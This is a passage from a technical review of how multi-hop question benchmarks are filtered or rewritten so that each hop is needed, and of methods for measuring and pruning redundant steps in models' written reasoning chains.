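The third check can also be too strict, because the model is given only the evidence sentences, with no distractors. For the lighthouse question, removing E1 would leave a single sentence about an architect from Norway. The model would probably guess "Norway", and the pipeline would throw out the question even though the remaining sentence doesn't connect that architect to the lighthouse.

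Even when a question passes the third check, a search agent can still find a missing fact on some other page. WebDetective prevents this by running on a controlled copy of Wikipedia that masks the names along the route. An agent can discover the entity vᵢ only by visiting the page of vᵢ₋₁, so it can't find Graham through a mention in an unrelated article.

Even so, some questions have a second route. For example, one question asks which compilation album includes the song "Loneliness of a Middle Distance Runner". The intended route goes through the single that had the song as a B-side, but an agent can also find the answer through the band's discography. The scoring accepts either route. It also accounts for differences in what models remember by testing each model directly on any hop it skipped, for example with the prompt "Kane Cornes has brother ___".

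*Demystifying deep search* reports that about 450 questions passed all three automatic checks and went to human review, but not how many candidates each check removed. Two researchers spent two to three minutes on each question, about 20 hours in total, and kept 200, rejecting more than half. Some of the rejected questions contained subtle hints, which the checks weren't designed to find. In others, the evidence didn't address the question or had a logical gap. The second check should have caught those, but Qwen may have filled the gaps with its own knowledge or a good guess.

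*AgenticRAGTracer* (You, Yu and Zhang, 2026) uses the same three checks in a pipeline that extends two-hop questions to three and four hops. It repeats the checks after each extension, so a hop that was necessary in the shorter question must still be necessary in the longer one. The pipeline's default model was GPT-4o-mini, a small model that knows less than a frontier model, so more questions would pass its memory check. Three people then judged every question, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.65, and the final set has 1,305 questions.

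### From text to video

*LongVidSearch* (Yu, Duan and Zhang, 2026) applied the idea to videos that average 26 minutes. Each hop's evidence is a short clip, and a question with k hops should need exactly k clips. The table shows how the pipeline reduced 11,612 candidates to 3,000. The figures marked "about" are calculated from the reported percentages.

| Stage | What it removes | Questions left |
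|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 writes questions from the clips' captions | | 11,612 |
| Overlap rule | Questions whose clips overlap in time | 11,423 |
| Leak check by GPT-5 | Questions that give away their own answer | about 7,500 |
| Logic check by GPT-5 | Broken reasoning, or details missing from the captions | 6,784 |
| One-clip-missing test by GPT-5 | Questions that don't need every clip | about 3,660 |
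| Visual check by Qwen3-VL-235B | Mismatches between captions and video | 3,392 |
| Human audit | Remaining faults | 3,000 |

The one-clip-missing test rejected 46.0% of the questions that reached it, even though all of them had already passed a logic check. A sensible chain of reasoning is therefore weak evidence that the chain is needed to answer the question.

LongVidSearch hides one clip at a time and keeps a question only if GPT-5 replies "INSUFFICIENT" every time. WebDetective's third check instead requires a failure to give the right answer. If GPT-5 guesses wrongly when a clip is hidden, LongVidSearch rejects the question, but WebDetective would keep it. LongVidSearch also keeps a question that GPT-5 could have guessed correctly if it replies "INSUFFICIENT" instead of guessing.

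Two of the paper's examples suggest that this happens. One question is which book a woman has on a train ride and again in a later scene. The first clip shows the title, *The Vegetarian*, and the second shows her with a red book. A viewer who saw only the first clip could give the title, since the question already states that the same book comes back. Another is which three cities appear repeatedly on maps of Italy. The evidence is three maps that each label Rome, Ravenna and Naples, but any two should be enough. GPT-5's output may have meant that it couldn't confirm the answer, rather than that it couldn't give one.

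The human auditors also looked for questions that didn't need all their clips. They rejected 11.6% of the questions they received, and a blind review of 100 finished questions found no errors, but the auditors seem to have missed at least these two examples.

Yu and colleagues then gave ten models the gold clips, and all ten answered at least 96.8% of the questions correctly. When the models had to find the clips themselves, the best one, GPT-5, answered 42.4% correctly. The difficulty is therefore mostly in finding the clips, which shows that a question can need several pieces of evidence without needing difficult reasoning. The models also read captions instead of watching the clips, so the benchmark is more like text search than one would expect of a video benchmark.

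### Rewriting questions instead of discarding them

Filtering can only select from the questions already in a set. REALHOP, the framework from Tao and colleagues, takes existing questions and changes their evidence in three ways so that every hop should be needed.

REALHOP replaces the people and things in a question with invented ones. In the paper's running example, Alan Reed, *River Notes* and the North Museum become Evan Hale, *Winter Letters* and the Harbor Museum. *Winter Letters* doesn't exist, so a model can't answer from memory where it is on display. REALHOP also splits the fact for at least half of the hops, always including the last, into two sentences. For example, one sentence lists *Winter Letters* under entry E7 of a catalogue, and another gives the Harbor Museum as the venue for entry E7.

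**Complete competing paths.** For each hop, REALHOP adds a similar fact that doesn't meet the question's requirement, along with everything needed to reach a wrong answer from it. For example, Evan's son wrote *Winter Letters*, on display at the Harbor Museum, while his nephew wrote *Cedar Pages*, on display at the West Museum. If the question is about the son, a model can't find the answer just by looking for a museum. In the lighthouse example, adding "Tomas Brill repaired the Orrin Lighthouse" would be enough, since E3 already includes the fact that Brill comes from Portugal.

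REALHOP adds the new sentences to existing passages, keeps the original text, and records exactly where it put each fact, so researchers can find the evidence for a hop and delete it.

Automatic checks and a language model's review then remove faulty items, but Tao and colleagues didn't use deletion tests to decide which questions to keep. The Behavioral Necessity Rate (BNR) of the finished set is therefore an independent test of the method. WebDetective and LongVidSearch selected their questions using deletion tests, so repeating those tests with the same model would mostly confirm the selection.

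Rewriting the 790 MuSiQue questions from the audit raised the average BNR from 27.4% to 94.4%. It also made the questions harder, and accuracy on the full text fell from 86–89% to 68.5–83.5%. The fall in accuracy doesn't explain the rise in BNR, because BNR still rose by 67 to 70 points on questions that a model answered correctly in both versions. On the rewritten questions, about 90% or more of right answers survived the deletion of background text, compared with about 6% for the deletion of gold evidence, so the models had not become fragile in general.

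Tao and colleagues built partial versions of 73 questions to see what each change contributed. "Strict" competing paths fail only at the hop they target, while "flexible" ones may fail at a later hop instead. For example, a flexible path may lead to a manuscript by the right person that a museum keeps in storage instead of on display. The BNR column covers the three current models.

| Version | Accuracy, three current models | Accuracy, six older models | BNR |
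|---|---|---|---|
| Original MuSiQue | 94.9% | 65.5% | 23.3% |
| Renamed and split evidence, no competing paths | 93.0% | 58.8% | 57.9% |
| The same, with flexible paths | 89.8% | 34.2% | 85.2% |
| The same, with strict paths | 87.9% | 25.3% | 86.8% |
| The same, with both | 82.8% | 19.5% | 91.3% |

For the current models, renaming and splitting more than doubled the BNR and barely reduced accuracy. This suggests that many of the answers that had survived deletions came from memory, though the experiment didn't measure the effects of renaming and splitting separately. Even with invented names, about 42% of deletions didn't change the answer. The models can't have remembered those answers, so they must have worked them out or guessed them from the remaining text.

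Competing paths account for most of the remaining rise, but part of their effect comes from misleading the model. Without E1, a model that guesses between the two architects is right half the time. If the text also states that Brill repaired the lighthouse, the model will probably choose Brill and be wrong nearly every time. This raises the BNR, even though E1 is no more necessary than before. Decoys also mislead the model when nothing is missing, since about two-thirds of the wrong answers on the full text exactly match the end of a planned competing path.

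This may be an acceptable way to raise the number for a benchmark. When a text contains a complete path to a wrong answer, a right answer is better evidence that the model used the relation that separates the two answers.

Tao and colleagues also rewrote 81 questions from FRAMES, a set that links to Wikipedia articles but doesn't mark hops. The BNR, which had been 6.6% to 8.1% depending on the model, rose to about 89%. For 216 questions in very long documents, they wrote new chains from scratch, and the BNR was above 96%. The three models in that test answered only 27% to 41% of the questions correctly, so each BNR is based on fewer than 90 questions. The new questions separate models much better than the ones they replaced, widening the gap between the best and worst of 16 models from 13.9 to 59.2 points in a multiple-choice format.

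This method makes the questions artificial. People rarely need to trace a manuscript through a catalogue number, and every chain exists because a program planned it. The invented names may also make the evidence easier to find. The surrounding passages are about real people, so a model can search for "Evan Hale" and ignore most of the text. The hard part would then be choosing between the planned paths rather than finding the relevant facts.

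The rewriting seems reliable. Reviewers accepted 98 of 100 sampled MuSiQue rewrites. In the other two, a pronoun in the gold evidence pointed to the wrong person.

### Why difficulty is a poor substitute

Running a deletion test on every question takes a lot of work, and keeping only the questions that models get wrong takes less. Gu, Tong and colleagues (2026) did this for four-hop questions in *Omanic*. They started from the two-hop questions in MuSiQue and looked up further facts about the answers in Wikidata, a database of facts stored as triples. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then combined the questions and facts into four-hop questions, each with at least one step of arithmetic or counting.

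For the training set, four small models tried each question, and the pipeline discarded any that two or more of them answered correctly. This removed 3,415 questions (25%) and left 10,296. Each question has four answer options. If the models chose among them, independent guessing alone would produce two or more right answers on 26% of questions, so the filter may have removed few questions beyond those the models guessed correctly by luck.

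The evaluation set got much more human attention. Ten students spent about 300 hours checking every fact and calculation in 1,172 candidate questions against Wikipedia, roughly 15 minutes per question, and 967 survived. But Gu and colleagues didn't test whether each hop was needed. Their published example asks about a political party in the country of the author of *Candida*. The reader is meant to identify George Bernard Shaw, then Ireland, then calculate that there are 35 ways to choose a committee of 3 from 7 people, then find the party founded 35 years before 1968, which is Fine Gael. All four options in the multiple-choice version are Irish parties, so the reader can skip identifying Shaw and Ireland.

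The separate sub-questions are still useful for diagnosis. When models didn't write out their reasoning, they answered only about 60% of the full questions correctly, even though they could answer every sub-question. Combining the facts was therefore difficult, even if some questions didn't need all of them.

A question generator rewarded for difficulty can also produce questions that don't need multiple hops. Dr. Zero, a system from early 2026, trains a search agent without human-written questions. One model, the proposer, writes questions from Wikipedia passages and is rewarded for those that are difficult for a second model, the solver. In *Dr. Free*, Qian, Liang and colleagues (2026) reran this system and examined its questions. With Qwen2.5-3B as the proposer, almost all of the 20,201 questions labeled as multi-hop came from a single passage with no searching, and in 96.4% of cases the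 passage already contained the answer. One "three-hop" question is about the fundamental group of a topological group, and the passage states that the fundamental group is abelian.

Dr. Free, their replacement, rewards a question for needing its evidence. It first draws a chain of facts from Wikidata and a passage for each entity in the chain, and the proposer writes a question from these. A scoring model then measures how probable the right answer A is with different amounts of text. Let ℓ(A | q, c) be the average log-probability per token of A, given question q and text c. The gain is

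g = ℓ(A | q, all passages) − max ℓ(A | q, b), over every shortcut b

The shortcuts are no text at all, the starting passage alone, the results of a single search, and each passage in the chain alone. A question earns a reward only if g is positive, which means the full evidence must beat the best shortcut. The reward levels off at 3 so that a few very large gains don't dominate. In one example, g fell from 9.754 to −0.117 when single passages were added to the comparison, because one passage supported the answer slightly better than all of them together. The question therefore earned nothing for its evidence.

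This takes less compute than measuring difficulty, because the scoring model only rates a known answer, while Dr. Zero's solver attempts every question several times. Qian and colleagues report that training the proposer took less than a seventh of the time.

They then had GPT-4o try to answer 100 questions from each method using one shortcut at a time. The middle column is for questions built from the same kind of Wikidata chains but with the old reward for difficulty.

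| Shortcut that was enough | Dr. Zero | Wikidata chains, difficulty reward | Dr. Free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 17% | 48% | 5% |
| Starting passage | 81% | 20% | 3% |
| One search | 65% | 45% | 2% |
| Any single passage | 88% | 51% | 5% |

Starting from a real multi-hop chain doesn't guarantee that a question needs every hop. In the middle column, half of the questions built this way needed only one passage, and nearly half needed none. Dr. Free did far better, though the audit covers only shortcuts that Dr. Free's reward already penalizes.

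Its reward is also weaker than a leave-one-out test, because it checks that no single passage is enough but not that every passage is needed. A three-hop question that can be answered without one of its passages can still earn a full reward. Some questions also have more obvious problems. One published three-hop example asks for the creator of the James Bond novels, and also describes an airport named after him in the country of an Olympic athlete. A reader who knows that Ian Fleming wrote the novels can answer without using the airport, the country or the athlete.

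Training on these questions helped. A 3-billion-parameter model averaged 37.5% over seven benchmarks, compared with 34.3% when the reward was for difficulty and 34.0% when it combined the two. On MuSiQue, the scores were 17.2%, 12.1% and 13.7%, respectively. The best mix had equal numbers of one-, two- and three-hop questions, and adding an equal number of four-hop questions lowered the average to 34.9%. Qian and colleagues suspect this is because long chains produce less reliable questions. That may be true, but the average was also low, at 35.1%, for a mix with no four-hop questions and more one-hop ones.

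### What the filters select for

Every check that uses a model favors questions that exploit that model's weaknesses. A question is more likely to pass a memory test if it concerns an obscure person, and more likely to pass a deletion test if the model is bad at guessing. More questions therefore pass when the model is weak, and the results stop being valid as models improve, as happened with MuSiQue.

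An experiment with Dr. Free suggests how closely questions can fit the model that scores them. The system normally replaces its scoring model with a better-trained one after each round. When Qian and colleagues kept the original for a second round, the solver earned more reward on its training questions, but its validation score on held-out questions fell from 0.363 to 0.243. With the usual replacement, the score stayed at about 0.37. They attribute the drop to the proposer adapting to one scoring model, so that its questions no longer taught anything general. A pipeline that filters a dataset once with a single model never replaces that model, but checking the finished questions with several models from different developers would at least show how much the selection depended on it.

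The filters also select for facts with only one source. WebDetective masks the other mentions, while REALHOP invents facts that appear nowhere else. Dr. Free draws its chains from Wikidata5M, a subset of Wikidata. It uses only about 40 of the subset's roughly 800 relation types, mostly ones with a single value, such as a book's author or a product's manufacturer. This avoids questions like the one about the mountain near Portland, but it also excludes questions with several good answers.

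Ordinary documents can state the same fact more than once. Yuan and colleagues found a second copy of a required fact in about a fifth of their questions about long documents. Someone who wants to know where an architect came from might find the answer in an encyclopedia, an obituary and a local newspaper, and would trust it more if all three agreed. That question would fail a strict deletion test, because any one of the sources can be removed without losing the answer. Question sets built with this test can show whether a model can join facts, but they rarely test whether it can confirm a fact with a second source or notice when two sources disagree.

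## Finding and cutting written steps that the answer does not need

Deleting evidence shows whether a question needs a hop. Researchers run similar tests on the steps a model writes, mainly because long chains are slow and expensive. A written step is harder to remove than a passage because the model can often work it out again. Most of these experiments also use mathematics problems, so their results may not fully carry over to multi-hop questions.

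### Replacing a step and regenerating the rest

*Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* gives each step a score for how much the answer depends on it. Start with a chain S that reaches the right answer y. Replace step t with something else, then have a model write a new continuation from that point, known as a rollout. If S′ is the resulting chain, the step's probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) is

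PNS = P(S leads to y, and S′ does not)

A high PNS means that the chain works with the step and usually fails without it. The method considers only chains that have already given the right answer and assumes that they always would. The first condition then drops out, which leaves 1 − P(S′ leads to y). To estimate this, a model generates k rollouts, and a validation model V scores each one on its logic as well as its answer:

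PNS ≈ 1 − (1/k) · Σ V(S′ᵢ)

If V accepts four rollouts out of five, the PNS is 0.2, and the step was probably not needed.

The pruning algorithm works through the chain from the first step to the last:

1. Confirm that the whole chain gives the right answer. If it doesn't, stop.
2. Write an alternative to the current step and generate k rollouts from it.
3. Calculate the PNS. Keep the step if it is above a chosen threshold, and otherwise drop it.
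4. Move on to the next step.

The table shows results for chains by Qwen2.5-72B, an ordinary language model, and DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems, MATH-500 contains competition math problems, and AIME is a much harder math competition. CommonsenseQA is a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

| Chains | Steps before | Steps after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
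|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, GSM8K | 8.1 | 2.0 | 90.0% | 97.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, CommonsenseQA | 3.7 | 3.0 | 69.7% | 74.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MATH-500 | 9.2 | 5.1 | 82.6% | 87.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, AIME | 12.5 | 12.3 | 16.7% | 23.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1, GSM8K | 6.7 | 3.2 | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME | 157.8 | 68.3 | 79.2% | 92.6% |

The share of steps cut depends on how much the model tends to write as well as on the problem. Qwen's chains lost three-quarters of their steps on GSM8K and almost none on AIME, which is harder. But DeepSeek-R1's chains lost 57% of their steps on AIME, slightly more than on GSM8K.

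Pruning alone shouldn't raise accuracy, because the algorithm prunes only chains that are already right. The gain may come from the procedure's use of the answer key and its many extra attempts at each problem. In a fairer comparison, three small models trained on 1,229 pruned chains all wrote shorter solutions to MATH-500 problems than the same models trained on the unpruned versions. Two were also more accurate, and the third was 3.4 points less accurate.

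PNS can score a needed step as unnecessary when the rollout model can rederive it. Suppose the algorithm replaces step 1 of the lighthouse chain, which names Clara Venn as the designer, with "The lighthouse has an architect." The model still has access to E1, so it writes "Clara Venn designed it" in the next step and continues to Norway. The rollout succeeds, so the PNS is 0 and the algorithm drops the original step, even though that step carried out the first hop.

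To prevent this, the method requires the new continuation to differ in meaning from the text it replaces. Under a strict version of that rule, no rollout could mention Venn, every rollout would fail, and the PNS would be 1. The same step can therefore score 0 or 1 depending on how strictly the system applies the rule. A loose rule tests whether the model needed to write the step down, while a strict one tests whether another route to the answer exists. In another run, DeepSeek-V3's pruned GSM8K chains averaged only 1.3 steps and 29 tokens, so the model was probably doing some of the reasoning without writing it down.

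### Cutting the chain short

A simpler test stops the model partway through its reasoning and makes it answer. Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, did this after every step of 1,880 correct chains from four reasoning models. If a chain has N steps and k* is the earliest step after which the model gives the right answer, its redundancy is

ρ = 1 − k*/N

A 20-step chain that already gives the right answer after step 4 has a redundancy of 80%. Zhai and colleagues gave the same partial chains to GPT-4o-mini to test whether another model could also answer without the later steps.

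| Model that wrote the chain | GSM8K, same model answers | GSM8K, GPT-4o-mini answers | MATH-500, same model answers | MATH-500, GPT-4o-mini answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.8% | 58.1% | 69.0% | 58.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 92.5% | 59.7% | 91.0% | 60.2% |
| R1-Distill-7B | 67.5% | 34.1% | 61.3% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 90.6% | 33.5% | 90.9% | 31.0% |

In one extreme case, DeepSeek-R1 wrote 86 steps about the domain of log x² when the first was enough. The other 85 reached the same conclusion in different ways and discussed which base the logarithm might have. However, a 45-step chain about number bases needed every step. Redundancy fell as problems got harder, but was still 46% to 85% at the hardest level of MATH-500.

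These figures probably overstate how much of the reasoning was wasted. In six of the eight combinations of model and dataset, the median chain needed only its first step, which suggests that the model could often have answered without any written reasoning. The formula can't show this because its shortest partial chain has one step. Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) tested for it with five models in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*. Of the MATH-500 problems on which those models finished their reasoning, they set aside 17% to 28% because the model could often answer them without reasoning.

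Counting the earliest right answer also gives credit for lucky guesses. A model that has read about two architects and must answer after every step gets several chances to guess "Norway", and the formula counts the first correct answer even if the next one is wrong. Lucky guesses matter less in mathematics, where a problem rarely has just two plausible answers.

The test can also miss redundancy because it removes steps only from the end. If a model needed all four steps of the lighthouse chain before it could answer, ρ would be 0, even though the chain includes the lighthouse's height and names the architect twice.

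### Why deleting one step at a time fails

The obvious way to find unneeded steps is to delete them one at a time and see whether the answer changes, as in leave-one-out deletion of evidence. Zhai and colleagues tried this, and the answer changed for only 80 of 8,507 steps on MATH-500 and 125 of 3,042 on GSM8K. For DeepSeek-R1 on GSM8K, it changed for none of the 698 steps. Nikankin and colleagues also found that removing a single step rarely had any effect, and that replacing it with filler or a paraphrase made little difference.

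It's tempting to conclude that more than 90% of the steps can go. Each of them can go, but only if the others stay.

Suppose a reader gets the lighthouse question and the written chain but not the passages. Steps 1 and 3 both name Clara Venn as the architect, step 2 gives the height, and step 4 places her in Oslo.

| Steps the reader sees | Can the reader reach "Norway"? |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | Yes |
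| 2, 3, 4 | Yes, step 3 names Venn |
| 1, 2, 4 | Yes, step 1 names Venn |
| 2, 4 | No, nothing links Venn to the lighthouse |

Leave-one-out deletion marks steps 1, 2 and 3 as unnecessary. Removing all three leaves only "Clara Venn comes from Oslo", which doesn't answer the question. The test correctly measures whether each step can be removed on its own, but not whether several can be removed together.

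More generally, if adding steps never makes a chain worse, leave-one-out deletion finds only the steps that belong to every sufficient set. Here {1, 4} and {3, 4} are both sufficient, and they share only step 4. A chain that states every fact twice would have no such steps, however much reasoning the problem required. Deleting steps in pairs would catch a fact stated twice but not one stated three times. Yuan and colleagues had the same problem with evidence, so they hid every known copy of a fact.

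Reasoning models also tend to state the answer several times. When Zhai and colleagues kept only the last 5% of QwQ-32B's steps, the judge still got every answer right. If the judge can copy the answer from the end, removing one earlier step shows very little about whether that step was needed.

### Keeping only a subset

Nikankin and colleagues therefore looked for a small group of steps that is sufficient without the rest. They tested five models on two sets of competition problems, MATH-500 and HARP. They kept only problems that the model usually failed without reasoning, and they removed steps that stated the answer or were sufficient alone. They then cut everything after the point where the chain became sufficient, which left 34% to 64% of its steps, depending on the model and dataset.

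From this shortened chain they removed steps one after another, making each removal permanent only if the remaining steps T passed two tests. The first is sufficiency, the share of right answers when the model answers five times from T. The second is attainability, which measures how natural the remaining text is as a response to the question:

Attainability(T) = 1 − [PPL(T) − PPL(full chain)] / [PPL(bare answer) − PPL(full chain)]

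PPL is perplexity, which is low when a text is predictable to the model. The score is 1 for a subset as predictable as the full chain and 0 for one only as predictable as the bare answer. Both scores had to be at least 0.8. Without the attainability test, the smallest sufficient chain for any problem could be a single sentence that states the answer.

The researchers removed steps at random, in order of importance as ranked by Gemini 2.5 Pro, or in order of influence on later steps, calculated from the model's gradients. The table gives the share of the shortened chain that remained, with the range across the five models.

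| Order of removal | HARP | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 24–32% | 22–33% |
| Gemini's ranking | 32–41% | 31–43% |
| Influence on later steps | 23–28% | 18–31% |

Most steps could be removed regardless of the order in which they were considered. Ranking by influence left the smallest subset in nine of the ten combinations of model and dataset, usually by a few points. Random order did better than Gemini's ranking in all ten, but Gemini also chose which steps to consider first, so the two searches had different starting points.

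These percentages cover only some of the correct chains. After removing the steps that gave the answer away, the researchers kept only the chains that were still sufficient, which were 33% to 71% of the correct ones. The excluded chains may have relied on something in the deleted steps besides the answer.

In the lighthouse chain, which steps remain depends on the order in which a program tests them. Testing from first to last, it drops step 1, because step 3 still names Venn. It then drops step 2 and has to keep steps 3 and 4. Testing from last to first, it keeps step 4, drops steps 3 and 2, and has to keep step 1. Both results have two steps, and the program can't drop another step from either.

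The order in which steps are tested can also change how many remain. Suppose the chain had a fifth step, "The lighthouse's architect comes from Norway", which answers the question by itself. A program that tests this step first will drop it, because the other four are sufficient, and will end up with two steps instead of one. Only a search through every subset is certain to find the smallest sufficient set, and a chain of 50 steps has about 10¹⁵ subsets.

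Which step is kept also affects whether the remaining chain is supported. Step 3 begins with "So" and is inferred from step 1. If the passages are available, E1 supports step 3 even without step 1. In a mathematical chain, the only support for a result may be the calculation before it. If a pruner keeps the result but drops the calculation, the chain still reaches the answer but no longer justifies it.

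### Detecting repeats directly

A program can also look for steps that appear to repeat or add nothing, without removing them to see what changes. Language models usually judge this, and their judgments don't match the removal tests very well. Nikankin and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to predict whether individual steps were removable. When it saw the full chain, it was right at most 60% of the time on a set where guessing would score 50%. A small classifier that used the internal activations of the model that wrote the chain was right about 80% of the time or more.

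Some of Gemini's errors could come from the search choosing arbitrarily between duplicate steps. If steps 1 and 3 were duplicates and the search kept step 3, a judge that kept step 1 instead would be marked wrong on both. But the classifier did nearly as well on labels from random-order pruning, so chance can't have decided most of the labels.

*ChainPrune* (Pan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) removes repeats by combining several solutions to the same problem. It samples 16 solutions for each of 9,967 mathematics problems, then uses a program to compare the steps of the shortest solution with those of the others. Two steps count as equivalent if their embeddings are similar enough and swapping them doesn't make the model's predictions less certain. When two solutions share an equivalent step, the program can join the opening of one to the ending of the other, which sometimes gives a shorter solution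 than any the model wrote.

The program picks a correct path that is short in both steps and tokens. Both measures matter because the correct path with the fewest tokens also had the fewest steps on only 34% of problems. The researchers then train the model to prefer the chosen path to much longer paths and to longer wrong ones. Across five mathematics and programming benchmarks, this shortened chains by 26.8% on average without reducing accuracy.

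To find out which kinds of steps had disappeared, Pan and colleagues had three language models vote on whether each step of the MATH-500 solutions was valid, faulty, redundant or an invalid reflection (a check that doesn't help). The counts below are for a 7-billion-parameter model. The last column shows the change in each label's rate, which is its count divided by the average solution length. That length fell from 146 steps to 72.

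| Label | Before | After | Change in count | Change in rate per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 102 | 43 | −58% | −15% |
| Invalid reflection | 124 | 47 | −62% | −23% |
| Redundant | 132 | 45 | −66% | −31% |

Most of the reduction therefore comes from the solutions being half as long. The remaining steps are somewhat less repetitive, but the improvement is much smaller than the counts suggest.

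The counts also look low. They can't be averages per solution, because the three labels would then add up to more steps than a solution contains. If they are totals for all 500 problems, only about 0.2% of the original steps were redundant, compared with the 61% or more that Zhai and colleagues measured by cutting chains short. The gap could arise partly because the judges saw just three steps before and three after the one they were labeling, so a step that repeated something from ten steps earlier would look new. People reviewed the steps on which the judges disagreed strongly, but that doesn't show whether the reviewers would have accepted the labels on which the judges agreed.

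Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *CoTJudger*, look at the whole chain. GPT-5 divides it into steps and gives each one a role, such as intermediate inference, verification, correction, exploration, repetition or irrelevant. A program links the steps in a graph and adds shortcuts around repeats, abandoned attempts and checks. It then lists the routes from the question to a correct answer, shortest first, and GPT-5 accepts the first one from which the answer follows. If the chain has |V| steps and this route has L, then

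R = (|V| − L) / |V|

is the share of steps that the answer didn't need. On 896 problems in mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning, average redundancy ranged from 33% for Gemini 3 Pro to 87% for Qwen3-Max.

Comparisons between models need care because R counts steps, which differ greatly in size. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 4,160 tokens in about 11 steps, or nearly 390 tokens per step. DeepSeek-R1 used a similar number of tokens in 150 steps, or about 29 per step. Gemini may put more into each step, or its visible chain may be a summary of a longer hidden one. In either case, R doesn't count repetition inside a step.

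To test whether the shortest routes kept the essential reasoning, Li and colleagues had GPT-5 rewrite them smoothly with the final answer hidden, then gave the rewrites to the original models. The models still reached the answer 95.1% of the time, though on easy problems they might have done so without the route. Three runs of the whole pipeline agreed 94.2% of the time, so the labels are stable. But a judge can repeat the same mistake, so this consistency is little evidence of whether people would agree with the labels.

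Plain repetition seems to explain only part of the redundancy. Li and colleagues labeled 10% to 20% of steps as repetition or clarification in every subject they tested. Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought*, found that 10.8% of steps belonged to groups of steps with the same content. The rest of the redundancy consists of detours, abandoned attempts and checks, though researchers disagree about whether the checks are waste.

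### Are self-checking steps waste?

A check that confirms a correct result doesn't change the answer, so most removal tests will mark it as unnecessary. CoTJudger also treats such a check as redundant, because its graph has a shortcut around it. When a check finds a mistake, the shortcut skips both the mistake and the check, so CoTJudger counts even a check that corrected the answer as redundant.

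This is reasonable if the aim is to find the shortest explanation after the fact, but the model wrote each check before it was clear whether the check would find a mistake. Suppose a model writes 100 chains with one check in each, makes a mistake in 10 and corrects 6 of those mistakes by checking. It ends with 96 right answers, and in 90 of them the check changed nothing. A study of correct chains would therefore find 94% of the checks unnecessary, even though removing them all would reduce the number of right answers to 90.

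Zhai and colleagues tried stopping DeepSeek-R1 as soon as two consecutive steps mentioned the same final number, a sign that it might have settled on an answer. The rule cut the text by 68%, but accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 72.5% to 32.5%, because the model often restates an intermediate number before the last calculation. Their redundancy measure uses the answer key to find the right stopping point, and a model doesn't have the answer key on a new problem.

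Checking can also lead a model to replace a right answer with a wrong one. Li and colleagues classified what happened after a model first stated an answer as right to wrong, right to right, wrong to wrong or wrong to right. Models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 often corrected wrong answers, but they also abandoned right ones unusually often. If the model in the example above had changed six right answers to wrong ones while correcting six wrong ones, its checks would not have improved its accuracy.

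Zhai and colleagues blame overlong chains on training that rewards only the right answer, whatever the length. In their mathematical model, a problem requires K successful moves, each attempt succeeds with probability p, and checking contributes nothing. They state a theorem that no strategy with a finite expected length is optimal. This is too strong, because a model that keeps trying until it has K successes and then stops will always solve the problem, after K/p attempts on average. The proof does not cover this strategy because it assumes that the number of attempts does not depend on their results.

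The theorem holds for a model that can't detect whether it has succeeded, but such a model would benefit from checking its work, and the theory assigns no value to checking. We can still make the weaker claim that a reward for the answer alone gives a model no incentive to stop once it is right.

Banfi and colleagues separate extra steps that check or explore from path inefficiency, which is reasoning that takes a more roundabout route than it needs to. For three models on science and general-knowledge questions, they report an average path-efficiency loss of 49.0%. This loss may not equal the share of steps that could be cut, but it suggests that a developer could shorten chains considerably before removing any checks. Longer chains contained more checking and exploration and were often less efficient. Language models supplied the labels here too.

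### From mathematics to multi-hop questions

None of these experiments gave a model a multi-hop question with its passages. The closest test is CommonsenseQA, where replacing steps shortened Qwen's chains only from 3.7 steps to 3.0. On multi-hop questions, Kwon and colleagues found many redundant and off-topic steps, and Yadav and colleagues found that models often add extra hops. Both studies relied on labels and did not remove steps to see whether the answer changed.

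The difference matters because in a mathematics problem the model has to calculate the intermediate results, and writing them down makes them available to later steps. The passages for a multi-hop question already contain every fact the answer needs. A model that loses step 1 of the lighthouse chain can read E1 again, so removal tests would probably find even fewer necessary steps than in mathematics. That would show only that the model didn't have to write the hop down, since it may still have needed to make the hop to reach the answer.

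Hiding the passages during the test would prevent this, since the reader would then have only the chain. But the test would still not check whether the steps are true. Without the passages, step 4 is necessary, so a pruner would keep the false claim about Oslo and cut the true claim about the lighthouse's height.

Duplicate steps make this worse. Suppose the model had written "Clara Venn comes from Bergen", which is true, and later "Clara Venn comes from Oslo", which is false. Either one leads to Norway, so a pruner working from first to last would delete the true statement and keep the false one, and the chain would still give the right answer. Checking support before pruning would avoid this, as long as the verifier recognized that Oslo was wrong.

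## How a verifier's errors combine across a chain

A pipeline that checks hops one at a time usually keeps a chain only if every hop passes. The verifier misjudges some hops, and a longer chain gives it more chances to do so. These errors combine the same way across the hops of an annotated chain and the steps of a written one.

Let e be the chance that a hop is faulty, a the false-acceptance rate and r the false-rejection rate. Assume for now that faults and verifier errors are independent from hop to hop. A chain of k hops is sound if all its hops are sound, which gives:

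Sound before filtering = (1 − e)ᵏ

Chains kept = [(1 − e)(1 − r) + ea]ᵏ

Sound after filtering = [(1 − e)(1 − r) / ((1 − e)(1 − r) + ea)]ᵏ

Sound chains lost = 1 − (1 − r)ᵏ

Suppose 10% of hops are faulty, and the verifier rejects 10% of sound hops and accepts 30% of faulty ones. A hop then passes with probability 0.81 + 0.03 = 0.84, and 96.4% of the hops that pass are sound. If hops are independent, the probability that every hop is sound in a chain of k hops that all pass is 0.964^k, which falls as the chain gets longer.

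| Hops | Sound before filtering | Chains kept | Sound after filtering | Sound chains lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 84.0% | 96.4% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 81.0% | 70.6% | 93.0% | 19.0% |
| 4 | 65.6% | 49.8% | 86.5% | 34.4% |
| 8 | 43.0% | 24.8% | 74.8% | 57.0% |

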